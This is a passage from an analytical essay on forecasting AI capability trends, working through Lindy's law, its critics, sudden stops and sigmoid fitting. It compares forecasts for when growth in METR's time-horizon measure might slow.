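
Repeated forecasts also make the record look worse than it is. Suppose a trend lasts 20 years and then stops. An analyst who predicts every year that it will stop within 12 months is wrong 19 times and right once. An analyst who always predicts that it will continue has the opposite record, but neither has learned anything about when the trend will end. The second analyst is right more often, but the one wrong forecast may be very expensive for someone who has just built a factory.

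Solar power also fits poorly with Alexander's advice that forecasters should understand the process behind a trend where they can and use a simple rule only when they can't. The energy agency used a detailed model of energy markets and policies, but someone who knew nothing about energy would have done better by drawing a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

### Lindy's law, worked through

The simple rule is Lindy's law. Alexander applies it to AI by dating the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. He gives the trend a 22% chance of ending within the next two years.

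The number comes from an argument that the astrophysicist Richard Gott made popular. Suppose that an observer comes upon a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the AI trend is seven years old and ends within two more years, its whole life is less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of it has already passed. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. In general, the chance that a process of age t ends within another s years is

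s / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so the median forecast is seven more years. Alexander also says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite. The probability of lasting another s years, 7/(7 + s), falls so slowly that very long durations dominate the average.

The distinction changes the answer considerably. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from other civilisations might last, defines the law by the mean. It shows that if the mean remaining life equals the present age t, the chance of lasting another s years is (t/(t + s))². For the AI trend, with t = 7, the chance of ending within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, and the median remaining life is under three years.

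Even with the median version, the forecast depends on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 16 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 9 years |
| METR's series, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |

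Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. By his own wording, the age of a mysterious trend should be measured from when it last changed shape. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, which would favour the bottom row. The 50% would then be the chance of any change of pace, including another acceleration, rather than the chance of a slowdown.

The physicist Carlton Caves raised a deeper objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* in 2000 and defended it in a 2008 paper of the same name. He accepts that an observer who arrives at a random time has a 2/9 chance of arriving in the last 2/9 of a process's life, but argues that this holds only until the observer learns the process's age. After that, the forecast depends on how long the observer believes such processes usually last, excluding lifetimes shorter than the current age. For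 example, we know enough about human lifespans not to give an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160.

The AI Impacts technology series contain about one stop for every 26 years of progress. If old and young trends are equally likely to stop, the chance of a stop within two years is about 8%, roughly a third of Alexander's figure. This sample is too small and unrepresentative to prove him wrong, but it shows that even using Lindy's law means making an assumption about how long trends last.

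Lindy's law also leaves out known causes, as Alexander intends, and this affects both the size and the timing of the risk it estimates. Under the formula, the next year is always the most dangerous, with a 12.5% chance of the trend ending in the first year, 9.7% in the second and 5.3% in the fifth. The evidence on AI's inputs suggests nearly the reverse, because companies have already ordered much of the computing capacity for the next year or two, while several limits on its growth tighten between 2028 and the early 2030s.

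The forecast is even harder to believe for distant years. The formula gives the trend a one-in-three chance of continuing until 2040. If capital spending by the four largest firms kept growing by 77% a year until then, it would be about nine times world output. Better software could conceivably replace spending as the source of progress, but that possibility needs a separate argument.

### Stopping without a bend

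The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that technology trends can stop without warning, so steady growth so far is weak evidence that it will continue. Lindy's law allows for a stop at any time, but a fitted sigmoid allows only for a gradual one, because its growth rate starts to fall long before it nears the ceiling.

Some limits have no effect on a trend until it reaches them. Suppose a firm doubles its computing power every seven months and has a fixed budget of $100 billion. The doublings arrive on schedule when spending is at $6 billion, $12 billion and $50 billion, and then stop when the budget runs out. No curve fitted to the earlier data could have revealed the budget, however precise the measurements. Processor clock speeds came close to this pattern, with rapid growth up to 2004 and very little afterwards.

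A trend may bend "without warning" on a graph of performance, but there are often warning signs elsewhere. Anyone who saw the firm's accounts would know about the budget, and chip engineers could measure voltage and heat while clock speeds were still rising. The argument is therefore a strong objection to curve fitting but a weak one to studying causes. It also doesn't give a date or a probability, so an investor could have used it against Moore's law in 1975 and missed decades of growth.

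A sudden stop would also take time to recognise. If the trend had been doubling every seven months and progress stopped today, the best model would be at half the trend level after seven months, which is within METR's usual error. After 14 months it would be at a quarter of the trend level, which would be hard to explain as noise. Ordinary gaps between major models can also look like a stop. Someone who declared the trend over in February 2024, near the end of GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index, would have been wrong, because progress sped up soon afterwards.

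### Choosing between the methods

Curve fitting, Lindy's law and the three conditions use different evidence, and they give quite different forecasts for AI:

| Method | Evidence it needs | Forecast for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a sigmoid | Past performance | An inflection in June 2025, or in the near future | The ceiling is almost unconstrained until the trend is about halfway there |
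| Lindy's law | The start date | A 22% chance of ending by 2028, with even odds by 2033 | The start date is debatable, and the law ignores causes |
| Checking the three conditions | Physical limits, supply, budgets and methods | Slower growth in compute between about 2028 and the early 2030s | Limits on inputs may not carry over to performance |

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, extrapolation without a ceiling has worked reasonably well for Moore's law but can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It is probably the best method for the next year, since a trend with a one-in-five chance of ending within two years is much more likely than not to continue for at least one. Fitting a sigmoid adds little over so short a period, but it becomes useful once growth has clearly slowed, because the data then contain information about the ceiling.

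The conditions have an advantage for forecasts of three to ten years because forecasters can use them to tie a slowdown to a cause and a date. They can check whether power stations and chip factories are under construction, and change the forecast if they are. A forecast based on Lindy's law would be the same whether companies were doubling their orders or cancelling them.

But people who study causes also tend to predict limits too early. Lithography experts understood the optics but were wrong about the limits for decades, Villalobos and colleagues first expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, and the energy agency's detailed model was less accurate than a straight line. Analysts can usually list the current obstacles but not how they will be overcome. It is therefore sensible to treat a slowdown date derived from the conditions as the earliest likely one, and to leave a substantial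 chance that the trend continues past it.

The forecast based on the conditions also needs a result that would count against it. If the leading labs' compute grows only 2.5-fold a year from 2028, the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies that the time horizon will double about every ten months. After three years, the horizon would be about 12 times as long, compared with 35 times if it kept doubling every seven months. METR's usual error is about a factor of two, so three years should be just enough to distinguish the two growth rates.
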